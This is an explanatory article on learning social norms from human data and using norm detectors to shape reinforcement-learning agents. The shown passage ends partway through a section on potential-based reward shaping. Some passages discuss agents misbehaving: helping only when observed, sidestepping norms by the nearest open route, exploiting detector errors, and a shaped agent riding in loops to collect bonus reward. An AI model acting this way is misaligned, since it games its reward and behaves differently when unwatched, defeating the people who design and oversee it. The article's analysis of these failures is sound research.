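# Learning social norms from human behaviour to guide reinforcement-learning agents in cooperative games

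## Conventions, norms and why the best-scoring move can fail with people

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward it collects over time. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. Supervised learning instead trains a model on many inputs paired with the right answers, such as positions from human games paired with the moves people made. The model learns to predict the answer for new inputs.

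Researchers who want agents to play well with people have combined the two methods. They train a model on human behaviour or human judgements to score how conventional or approved an action is (a norm detector), then use the scores to guide an agent that would otherwise only pursue reward. The usual test bed is a cooperative game, in which the players gain by working together. The general mathematical form of such a game is the Markov game, in which each agent picks an action at every step, and the current state and the agents' actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of every possible next state. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, for instance, use Markov games to study how agents can learn a community's rules.

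In self-play, an agent learns a cooperative game by training with copies of itself, or with partners that learn alongside it, so no human has to take part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Cooperative Agents* explains that when a partner's policy is fixed, reinforcement learning searches for the best response to that policy. The best response may be different with a different partner. A high training score is therefore evidence of how well the agent plays with its training partners, but only weak evidence of how well it plays with anyone else.

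### Conventions and social norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in his 1969 book *Convention*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), he was analysing regularities that a group widely observes but that are not forced on it. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention, while eating and sleeping are not, because everyone has to do them. A convention also doesn't require an agreement. David Hume's much older example is of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without discussing it.

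In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and some games have several. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* restates Lewis's idea of convention in these terms. Each player strongly prefers coordinating to failing to coordinate, and is nearly indifferent about how they coordinate. A convention is the regularity by which a population reliably picks one of the equilibria. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this as arguably still the received view in philosophy, though it argues that a single person can also have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that coordinate past and future selves. Self-play produces something close to this, an arbitrary pattern that works perfectly among copies of one agent.

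People can be less indifferent between conventions than Lewis's picture suggests, because following one they dislike can still be their best move. In a game that the Cooperative AI Foundation uses for teaching, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Whoever gets their favourite scores 2, the other scores 1, and both score 0 if they split up. If the Bach lover always goes to Bach, the Stravinsky lover does best by going too, scoring 1 rather than 0.

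Social norms are a different matter. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), holds that conformity to a convention does not clash with self-interest, at least in material terms, while social norms "often go against narrow self-interest". They belong to mixed-motive games, in which players gain from cooperating but each is also tempted to act against the group. Her opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives exact conditions. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that

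- they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and
- they believe enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with sanctions behind the expectation (a normative expectation).

People's preference for following a norm is conditional on their expectations about other people. This distinguishes a norm from a habit, such as brushing one's teeth, and from a moral commitment that a person would keep even if nobody else did. A norm can therefore still exist when those expectations have lapsed and so nobody is following it.

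In Bicchieri's example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. A player who wants only points does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Bicchieri argues that, given the right expectations, players who follow a norm of cooperation prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and prefer both to exploiting a cooperator. This turns the dilemma into a coordination game with two equilibria. If the other player then defects, the norm follower may revise her expectations and go back to playing the original game.

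The word "ought" alone does not show that a rule is a norm. People say that one "ought to" drive on the right, but Bicchieri reads that "ought" as prudential, meaning that drivers should keep right for their own safety. The "ought" in "you ought to divide the cake equally" expresses an obligation, which matters exactly when someone could take a bigger slice.

### The corridor

Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each steps to their own right or left. If both choose the same side, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score -1.

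| | Partner keeps right | Partner keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps right | 1 | -1 |
| Agent keeps left | -1 | 1 |

Keeping right and keeping left are both conventions in Lewis's sense. If the agent keeps right with probability *a* and its partner does so with probability *p*, the agent's expected score is the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, which simplifies to (2*a* - 1)(2*p* - 1).

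In self-play the partner is a copy, so *p* equals *a* and the score becomes (2*a* - 1)². That is 0 when the agent picks sides at random and 1 when it always keeps right or always keeps left. The agent will learn to always keep to whichever side it happens to favour slightly at the start. The reward is the same for both sides, so training ends with a perfect score either way.

Among strangers, an agent that always keeps right scores 2*p* - 1, which is 1 in a building where everyone keeps right and -1 in a building where everyone keeps left. If each convention is equally likely, it averages 0, the same as an agent that flips a coin, so its training has not helped it with strangers. More self-play cannot help either, because its self-play score is already at the maximum.

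The agent lacks a fact about other people that is easy to get. Where nine people in ten keep right, keeping right earns 0.8 on average and no other policy does better. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) makes adopting a particular existing convention its explicit goal, in contrast to work in which agents develop their own. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, had already tried adding observed behaviour to self-play, in a traffic game among other settings. Larger games are harder than the corridor mainly because they contain many such arbitrary choices, some of which depend on others.

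### Norms as information and norms as constraint

Suppose a colleague drops some papers in the same corridor. The agent earns 10 for reaching its destination on time and 7 if it stops to help. Everyone in the building stops to help and thinks badly of those who don't. An agent that has learned all this perfectly, but cares only about its reward, walks past. If the colleague never reciprocates, no belief about the colleague would make stopping worth the 3 points the agent would lose.

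In the corridor, the convention gives the agent information about what its partner will do, and following it is the best response to the real partner. With the dropped papers, the norm is a constraint, because following it means giving up reward the agent could have had. Bicchieri's norm followers come to want to comply once they have the relevant expectations, but a reinforcement-learning agent's reward stays as the designer wrote it. To make the agent help, the designer has to change the reward or restrict the agent's choices.

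For a convention, recordings of what people do can be enough to train the agent, and the score with real partners is a fair test of success. If a model of human behaviour gets the side wrong, collisions will quickly reveal the error. For a norm that lowers the game score, the designer needs evidence of what people approve of and must also decide how much reward the norm is worth. If a norm detector rates helping one point above walking past, the designer must multiply its rating by more than 3 before the agent stops to help. If the multiplier is very large, the agent may loiter in the corridor, waiting for someone to drop something. The designer can't use the game score to check any of this, because a detector that rates the wrong behaviour highly lowers the score just as a correct one does.

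The boundary moves when people retaliate. If colleagues remember who walked past and refuse to help them the following week, stopping to help may be in an agent's interest over many encounters, and the norm becomes partly a guide to how others will respond. An agent that has learned to help only in this way has a reason to help only when someone is watching. Bicchieri makes much the same point about people who comply out of fear or a wish to please, whose motive weakens when they are anonymous and their actions have little effect. On her account, the people who sustain a norm when nobody can check are those who comply because they regard the expectation as legitimate.

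### Are norms an easier target than values?

Some AI safety researchers have hoped that learned norms could be useful beyond games. Rohin Shah has argued for teaching AI systems human norms instead of the whole of human values. Values are hard to define and people do not fully know their own, so we are far from building a system that does exactly what we want. Perhaps it is enough to build systems that never fail so badly that people lose the chance to build better ones. Shah divides the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expects ordinary AI research to keep making progress on the first, and sees the danger of catastrophe in the second. Norms seem to teach what not to do. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things, and people who hire a cleaner don't write into the contract that the vases must not be broken.

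Shah adds that people manage to learn the norms of their society, which is some evidence that the problem can be solved, and that researchers can check a system against familiar norms today. He thinks only that norms are easier to learn than complete values, not that learning them is the easiest route to safety, and he grants that following norms is not obviously an optimisation problem. Part of the appeal is that human groups already work this way. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield makes the general claim that a shared judgement about what is and isn't acceptable aligns the members of a group.

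A comment in reply to Shah separates three ideas that he had grouped under "norm". The first is the difference between saying what not to do and saying what to do. The second is incompleteness. Norms rule out some behaviour and leave the rest open, so there is no single "norm-optimal" policy as there is a reward-maximising one. The third is that norms belong to groups. For example, a driver may not care which side of the road people use, but needs to know which it is. Shah agreed that the three could be separated, though he was more hopeful about research that tackled them together. The corridor example suggests that the separation matters. Keeping right is a norm only in the third sense, because it belongs to a group but tells the walker what to do and leaves very little open. Solving the corridor problem is therefore no evidence that a method will produce an agent that accepts constraints.

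The claim that most norms are prohibitions is weaker than it looks. The commenter thought that most societal norms are negative but offered helping an injured person as an exception, and the dropped papers are another. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) separate prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions because they affect planning differently. For example, a prescription creates a goal, while a prohibition halts one. When they asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, people could name some, and 95% of the norms mentioned applied to only one scene. This doesn't show whether prescriptions or prohibitions are more common, but it does count against treating positive norms as mere exceptions.

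The survey did not compare how many norms of each type people hold. In any case, inaction is not a safe default. As another reader pointed out to Shah, a robot that stands still in a doorway stops anyone from getting out.

Prohibitions are also the norms that recorded behaviour reveals least, because there is usually nothing to see when people comply. Bicchieri's examples are rules against staring at passers-by or touching people one doesn't know well, which newcomers to a country learn slowly, through mistakes. The absence of an act is some evidence that it is prohibited, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people would do it if they were free to. If they would do it on one occasion in five, twenty occasions without it would happen by chance only 1.2% of the time. If they would do it on one occasion in a hundred, twenty occasions without it would happen by chance about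 82% of the time, so the record shows almost nothing. Shah's answer is to look for signs of restraint in people's surroundings. For example, a clean carpet suggests that people avoid crossing it in muddy shoes. This helps only where restraint leaves a trace, and a learner still has to work out what people gave up.

Malle and colleagues describe a related problem with common behaviour. Many people at a beach eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing is a norm. A model could predict both correctly without distinguishing them. The evidence that queueing is a norm is that people do it even though waiting is a burden, and that they scold those who push in. Malle and colleagues conclude that observation alone is not enough, and recommend building some norms into an agent and letting it learn the rest from instruction, observation and feedback. They were writing about robots that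 watch people. A model trained on text can draw on far more explicit discussion of right and wrong, so there is somewhat less reason for pessimism, but the problem remains.

Human competence with norms is weaker evidence than Shah's argument needs, because people can be wrong about the norms of their own community. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which every Oregon landlord asked was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A detector trained on such guesses would reproduce the error. Groups also disagree with one another about what the norms are.

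The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a capable agent may treat a norm as an obstacle and, when it blocks one route to a goal, find the nearest route still open. People do this too. Bicchieri retells Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and who hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. They got around the norm of reciprocity without breaking it, by staying out of situations where it applied. Shah thought such evasion very likely if an AI system's norms were fixed in advance, but possibly manageable if the norms kept changing as fast as the world.

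## How a norm detector is trained from human behaviour

To build a norm detector, a designer collects examples of human behaviour, such as written descriptions, recorded games or survey answers, and labels each one with the answer the model should learn to produce. The designer trains the model on some of the examples, tests it on the rest, and turns its output into a score that an agent can use. The choice of label matters most, because it determines whether the model learns what people do or what they approve of. A label can come from a punishment or from whether an interaction went well, but the simplest are a judgement about a described action and the recorded action itself.

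A norm detector classifies a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing" as normative, meaning in line with social norms, or non-normative. The model produces a raw number, called a logit, for each class. Logits can take any value, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the logits are 2.0 for normative and 0.5 for non-normative, the powers are 7.39 and 1.65. The probability of normative is then 7.39 / 9.04, or 0.82, and the probability of non-normative is 0.18.

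Training also needs a measure of how wrong the model is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss:

L = -(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the correct label of example *i*. If the chores sentence is labelled "normative", it adds -ln 0.82, or about 0.20, to the sum. If it is labelled "non-normative", it adds -ln 0.18, or about 1.7. Confident mistakes add the most. For example, a correct label that was assigned a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss.

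An agent could then use the probability (0.82), the difference between the logits (1.5), or a plain yes or no. The logit difference has no upper limit, so one very confident judgement could outweigh the reward from the game. The probability avoids this because it can't exceed 1, but it measures the model's confidence in the class, not how strongly people feel. Littering and arson might both be classified as non-normative with a probability of 0.99. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) treats strength as a separate part of a norm, which can range from -1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. Training a detector to output strength requires graded labels, such as ratings on a scale.

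### Judgements of described actions

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) trains a model on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Stories rarely label behaviour as good or bad, but in this strip Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name supplies the label. The researchers extracted 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the names with pronouns so that the model would have to judge the behaviour. They trained it on half of the sentences and tested it on the other half.

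The best models started from BERT and XLNet, two language models already trained on large amounts of general text. Training on the comics raised BERT's accuracy on the test sentences from 61.4% to 90.8% and XLNet's from 60.6% to 84.6%. Two older kinds of neural network reached 75.4% and 68.7%.

A detector for a game has to judge actions that never appeared in a children's comic, so the more important test is on other texts. Frazier and colleagues used plot points from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for fiction writers, and plot summaries of science-fiction series and films. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The guessing column, calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, shows what a model would score by always choosing the more common class.

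| Test text | Guessing | BERT, comics only | XLNet, comics only | BERT, extra training | XLNet, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | about 51 | 90.8 | 84.6 | – | – |
| *Plotto* | about 74 | 74.1 | 54.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Science fiction | about 63 | 65.0 | 73.1 | 87.4 | 83.9 |

"Extra training" means further training on labelled examples of the new text. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) later quoted 83% and 85% for transfer without retraining. The original tables show at most 74.1% and 73.1%, from two different models, and scores above 80% only after retraining. On *Plotto*, 74.1% is no better than giving every example the same label. BERT had still learned something, because its answers correlated with the labels, which a constant guess would not do. But without new labels, this classifier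 will probably make many errors in a new setting.

Even these figures may be too favourable. Five people labelled each sentence in the two new collections, and the researchers dropped sentences on which the raters disagreed too much. This removed 38% of the *Plotto* phrases and 44% of the science-fiction events, presumably including most of the hard cases. The researchers also asked raters to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. Surprise depends more on what is usual than on what people approve of, so the labels mix the two.

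Twenty people who classified the comics under the same procedure agreed with the strip 81.8% of the time, nine points less than BERT. BERT was trained on about 700 sentences from the strip, so it could learn its authors' particular views and phrasing. The volunteers had no such preparation and were answering a slightly different question, so the gap doesn't show that BERT understands American manners better than Americans do.

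A larger release of the data supports the basic result. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) report that BERT scored 94.05% on held-out sentences. A model that detects positive and negative sentiment scored only 62.46%, so BERT detects more than cheerful language. On the smaller set of strips for which they also had images, BERT scored 72.9% from the text alone. It had 655 training sentences there and 832 in the larger set, a difference that seems too small to explain the 21-point gap. Adding the images raised the score to 76.77%.

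The classifier struggled with an example in which a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke his camera, and apologises, because a single label had to cover both the bad act of breaking it and the good act of confessing. The researchers tried to capture more by labelling the principle at stake, such as being responsible, from a list of 27. Human annotators often chose different principles for the same act, so the researchers used the language model GPT-4o to get more consistent labels, which people then checked. A classifier trained on these labels identified the main principle 52.9% of the time.

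Frazier and colleagues point out other limits. Their model reflects Western, specifically American, norms, and it processes one sentence at a time, although earlier events can change whether an act is acceptable. Training also works equally well with the labels swapped, which would produce a detector that classifies Goofus's behaviour as acceptable.

### Recorded moves

The other simple label is the action a person took. In behavioural cloning, the model is given a situation from a recorded game and learns to predict the human move, using the same cross-entropy loss with one class for each possible action. Every recorded move can serve as a training example without anyone having to judge it.

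The trained detector predicts what people usually do. In the corridor where nine people in ten keep right, the loss is lowest when the clone gives keeping right a probability of 0.9. This helps an agent predict its partner's move, but copying the clone isn't necessarily the best policy. An agent that samples its moves from the clone keeps left one time in ten and averages 0.64, less than the 0.8 it would get by always keeping right.

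A behavioural clone is trained to predict what people do, so its ratings are not evidence of what they approve of. On a road where most drivers speed, it will give speeding a high rating even if all of them disapprove of it. A low rating is also ambiguous, because an unusual move in a game may be rude, foolish or brilliant. A clone can therefore be enough to detect a convention, but not a norm that requires the agent to give up reward.

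Cloning has another weakness when the clone itself plays. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) describes the standard method as minimising error over the situations that the expert encounters. The clone's own mistakes can take it into situations that the expert never reached, where it is likely to make more mistakes because it was not trained on them. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the damage to the learner's inability to recover.

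Suppose a clone makes its first mistake with a probability of 0.001 on each move, and plays every move badly after that. On average, it will play 4.9 bad moves in a game of 100 moves and 18.8 in a game of 200. Doubling the length of the game almost quadruples the number of bad moves, which is what theorists mean when they say that the error grows with the square of the horizon, or length of the game. If the clone recovered after every mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

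One remedy for compounding errors is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner plays, an expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains again on the combined data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, error grows at least with the square of the game's length, even if the learner can question the expert. However, *How To Guide Your Learner* reviews results showing that DAgger's error grows only in proportion to the game's length if mistakes are recoverable. Many experiments have found that errors compound and that questioning the expert helps, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that this benefit may have causes other than the length of the task.

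A clone used only as a detector still has this problem. A reinforcement-learning agent explores, so it may reach positions that never occur in human play, and the clone will still return a confident-looking probability for each action there. Held-out accuracy doesn't measure how the clone performs on these positions, because the held-out data also comes from human games.

### Inferring a reward or a rule

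Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward that would explain the behaviour. If people often walk the long way round a lawn, the estimated reward may include a penalty for stepping on grass. An agent can then apply that penalty on a lawn it has never seen, where a clone would have no recorded path to copy. However, many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the result depends on which features the designer lets the reward depend on.

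Rule inference instead looks for an explicit rule, such as "do not pick up objects that belong to someone else". *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) argues that this suits norms better, and tests both approaches. Its example for inverse reinforcement learning is a simulated care robot. At each step the person may consent to care or withdraw consent, each with a probability of 0.1, and the robot should give care only if the last signal was consent. The robot can see any current signal and whether it gave care on the previous step, but not the person's standing preference.

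A program that knew the rule demonstrated it in 30 runs of 30 steps. Kasenberg and colleagues then inferred a reward from the demonstrations and let a robot maximise it. Over 500 trials, the robot did the wrong thing on between 30% and 70% of steps, a range centred on the 50% expected from flipping a coin. They blame the standard assumption that the right action depends only on the current state. They argue that a designer who wanted to fix this by adding the person's preference to the state would already have to know the norm to know what to add.

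The general point is sound, but the example looks weaker than they suggest. Since the state records the robot's last action, a robot could obey any new signal and otherwise repeat that action. This policy uses only the current state and follows the norm perfectly after the first signal. The inferred reward could not express this policy because it assigned values only to states. In this toy world, the next state depends only on the robot's action and chance, so the same action looks best in every state. A reward that depends on both state and action would work. A behavioural clone would also work, at least until its first mistake, which it would then repeat until the next signal.

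Rule inference searches for statements in a formal logic of time, with terms such as "always" and "until". It prefers short rules that the demonstrator breaks much less than random behaviour would. This comparison is a sensible way to avoid favouring rules that anyone would satisfy by accident. The researchers tested rule inference differently, in 50 trials on a four-by-four grid where the demonstrator pursued random rewards and followed no norm. An agent that obeyed the inferred rules still often scored nearly as well as the demonstrator. The researchers did not run rule inference on the consent task, where they say it could find the rule in principle but would take a long time. The study therefore doesn't show that one method beats the other on the same problem, and all its demonstrators were programs.

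Even a correctly inferred reward mixes the norm with everything else the demonstrator wants. In her master's thesis, *Norm Inference in Social Dilemmas*, Biancacci tries to separate them in a game where players harvest a shared resource and a norm reserves certain areas. She infers one reward from agents that follow the norm and another from an agent that ignores it, then uses the difference to flag where the norm applies. The demonstrators were again artificial, and the approach needs examples of people who don't follow the norm.

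A robot can also learn rules from what people explicitly forbid or permit. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns what it may do with other people's things. When someone tells it not to throw an object away, it looks for a rule that covers this case without forbidding actions that people have allowed, such as "forbid trash if owned by anyone". It narrows the rule if a later permission conflicts with it. People can also give the robot a rule directly, and a reprimand such as "No Baxter, that's mine!" gives it a prohibition, a claim of ownership and a general rule at once.

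The robot scores a prohibition by combining the rule with the probability that the relevant facts are true. If it assigns a 75% probability to a wallet belonging to someone, the prohibition on throwing the wallet away gets a value of 0.75, and the robot obeys if that value exceeds a threshold set by the user. In simulations with 20 blocks and three possible owners, the learned rules predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly when the robot was given the permissions and ownership of every block. When it was given permissions for a quarter of the blocks and ownership was uncertain, they predicted 76.1% correctly. Assuming that everything was allowed would have been correct 58.3% of the time.

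When the simulated robot had to learn while clearing the blocks away, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed it could throw anything away. The difference was smaller on a collecting task, 6.3 against 8.75. Tan and colleagues found that rules learned from little information often differed in meaning from the true ones, even when many predictions were right. A person can read and correct such a rule much more easily than the weights of a neural network. But the designer has to supply the vocabulary for the rules, and this robot could learn only prohibitions on its own actions.

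Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan study rule learning in a setting closer to cooperative games. Their agents start with a probability for each possible obligation or prohibition and update it as they see others follow or break that rule. The agents allow for occasional violations, so one offender doesn't make them abandon a rule.

### Asking a large language model

Large language models have learned from so much text that a designer can now skip most of the training and ask a model how appropriate an action is. The designer then needs human ratings only to check the model's answers.

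Language models can closely estimate everyday American social norms. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They used ratings from 555 Americans on a scale from 0 to 9 and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average for each scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's ratings were. Among later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

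The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they estimated the average rating while each person gave their own. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that a judgement of appropriateness is largely a report of a shared standard. The models' advantage hardly matters for a norm detector, since the designer wants the group's average.

GPT-4.5 made some large errors. It rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, and it rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. With about 40 ratings for each scenario, gaps this large are very unlikely to be chance. The models also tended to make the same errors, so averaging several models' ratings would help less than if their errors were independent. These errors are worrying because an agent that maximises a detector's score could settle on cases where the score is wrong.

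The close match also seems to depend on the society. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with surveys from 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Within each scenario, the models' estimates of which societies were more accepting correlated only loosely with the surveys, at 0.23 to 0.33 on average. The choice of model matters as well. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that open-source models systematically rated situations as more wrong than people did, while most of the closed models came close to human ratings. This is inconvenient for reinforcement learning, which may need millions of judgements and so favours a model that researchers can run themselves.

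All these ratings concern human behaviour, and people may not hold an AI agent to the same standard. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested this with the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say. For eight of the eleven possible splits, participants judged the same decision less appropriate when a language model made it than when a human did. So a detector that perfectly predicts judgements of human behaviour could still overrate how appropriate the same act is when an agent performs it.

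## Adding a detector's judgement to the reward or to the choice of action

A detector's score affects an agent only when a designer uses it in the agent's training or choice of action. In reward shaping, the designer changes the training reward so that approved actions receive a higher reward. In policy shaping, the designer keeps the reward unchanged and uses the score to raise or lower the agent's action probabilities. A filter blocks some actions entirely.

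Al Nahian and colleagues compared reward shaping with policy shaping in the first test of the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier on reinforcement-learning agents. They used the version trained only on the comics.

### Three worlds and three designs

The agents acted in three small text worlds. At each step the program gave them a list of available actions, so they didn't have to compose commands.

In Playground World, the agent is a member of a sports team who must collect and put on some gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help or annoy its teammates, neither of which affects its score. In Superhero World, the agent must get information about a bank robbery and then stop the robbers. It can do the informant a favour and persuade the robbers to surrender, or it can beat the informant and shoot the robbers, which takes fewer steps. In Clerk World, the agent works in a post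 office. There are ten forms, and it earns reward by finding and stamping them. Whenever it stops to help a customer or a coworker, one form becomes worthless, to represent the lost time.

Only Clerk World resembles the dropped papers in the corridor, because good behaviour there lowers the agent's reward. In Playground and Superhero World, good behaviour takes only a few extra steps.

All the agents had an actor-critic design. One neural network, the actor, produces a logit for each available action, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor learns to favour actions that turn out better than the estimate. A baseline agent trained on the task reward alone. The other three agents also used the detector's two logits, *n* for normative and *v* for non-normative:

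- GG-pos multiplies the task reward *R* by the normative logit, so the agent trains on *R* × *n*.
- GG-mix multiplies the task reward by the difference between the logits, so the agent trains on *R* × (*n* - *v*). If the detector considers an action more non-normative than normative, a positive reward becomes a penalty.
- GG-shaped trains on the unchanged task reward. It replaces the actor's logit *A* for each action with *A* × (*n* - *v*), then draws an action from the re-ranked list.

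The researchers also tried adding the detector's judgement to the training loss, but those agents generally failed to settle on a policy.

Al Nahian and colleagues trained each agent five times in each world and averaged the results. In Playground World and Superhero World, every design learned to earn the full task score. In Playground World, the researchers counted about 40% of the actions taken by GG-pos and GG-shaped as normative, while the baseline learned to skip such actions. In Superhero World, the baseline favoured the shorter, violent path. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful path, and GG-shaped favoured it less consistently. In Clerk World, the baseline, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone. Only GG-shaped helped regularly, and it earned about 40% of the best task score.

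The 40% figure for Playground World needs some caution because the researchers counted an action as normative if the task did not require it and it did not cause the task to fail. Taken literally, that definition includes annoying teammates and making fun of them. The paper doesn't report how much of the 40% was help and how much was rudeness.

### Two problems in the equations

The results in Clerk World are what one would expect from the equations for GG-pos and GG-mix. Neither agent receives a bonus for helping customers, because the detector's score is multiplied by the task reward, which is zero for helping. The paper suggests instead that the bonus was probably too small to make up for the lost forms. Suppose, in an example that is not in the paper, that stamping a form earns a task reward of 1 and the detector gives every action logits of 2.0 and 0.5. GG-pos then receives 2 for a stamped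 form and GG-mix receives 1.5, while both receive 0 for helping. Helping also destroys a form, so both agents do best by ignoring the customers, even with a perfect detector.

Multiplication works better in Superhero World because the detector judges the same actions that earn the reward. The agent is rewarded for obtaining the information, and the detector's score for how it did so can raise or lower that reward. In Playground World the optional actions again earn nothing, so the equation doesn't explain why GG-pos spends 40% of its time on them. The difference from the baseline may be due to chance variation in training, or the code may differ from the printed equation.

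A simple alternative is to add the detector's score to the reward instead of multiplying the two. Al Nahian and colleagues considered this but thought a sum would be hard to tune. If one part of the reward is too large, the agent ignores the other, and an agent that compromises between them may neither respect the norm nor complete the task.

The equation for GG-shaped has a different flaw, which the paper also doesn't discuss. When the actor's logits are negative, a higher *n* - *v* from the detector can make an action less likely. Suppose the actor gives helping and stamping the same logit, so each has a probability of 50%, and *n* - *v* is 1.5 for helping and 0.5 for stamping. If both logits are 1, multiplying them by *n* - *v* gives 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability of helping rises to 73%, as intended. If both are -1, the new logits are -1.5 and -0.5, and the probability of helping falls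 to 27%.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a pair of 1s and a pair of -1s give the same policy. Whether the detector encourages or discourages helping therefore depends on whether the actor's logits happen to be positive or negative. Multiplying can also make a bad action more likely, because a negative logit times a negative difference is positive. Adding the difference to the actor's logit would avoid the problem and give a 73% probability of helping in both cases.

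Al Nahian and colleagues note that a designer can strengthen or weaken the guidance by scaling the detector's output. With the printed formula, doubling the output doubles every adjusted logit, which makes the agent act more decisively on all its preferences, including those about the task. They don't report how often the actor's logits were negative, so we can't easily tell how much negative logits affected the results.

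### What the detector was rating

The detector judges sentences, so each action needed a description. To avoid choosing the wording themselves, the researchers recruited 50 people online to write them and kept three for each action. The program picked one of the three at random each time an agent needed a score. The table gives the detector's average ratings for some of the actions, and the last column is the difference between the two ratings.

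| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Avoid meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| Aid (Clerk World) | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.110 |
| Join meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Stamp | 0.361 | 0.271 | 0.090 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
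| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | -0.024 |
| Go north | 0.274 | 0.310 | -0.036 |

The paper calls these normalised confidences, but the two ratings for an action don't add up to 1, so they are not softmax probabilities from two logits. Their order is still informative. The detector rated helping teammates highest of these actions and gave beating the informant a negative difference. But it also rated avoiding the meeting above joining it, annoying teammates above stamping a form, beating the informant above going north, and shooting the robbers slightly above asking them to surrender.

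The low ratings for walking may help explain GG-shaped's poor task score in Clerk World. The clerk has to walk around to find the forms, and going north, south, east and west all had negative differences. Some of the missing 60% of the score could have been lost because of these ratings, not because the agent was being helpful. The researchers report that a fall in GG-shaped's score late in training did not come with an increase in normative actions. An agent distracted from its task will also help people more often by accident, and the study did not include a comparison with an agent whose choices were disturbed at random.

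Al Nahian and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by training GG-mix with one fixed set of descriptions at a time. In Superhero World, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets. With the other set, the detector misclassified some actions, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent ones. The world, the task and the available actions were the same for every set, so the difference came from the descriptions.

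### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping is much older than norm detectors. Designers mostly use it to speed up learning, by giving an agent small extra rewards on the way to a distant goal. But the agent may learn to pursue the extra rewards instead of the goal. For example, one agent was supposed to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, but it rode in a loop, collecting the same extra reward repeatedly.

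Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives every state *s* a number, Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(*s*′) - Φ(*s*)

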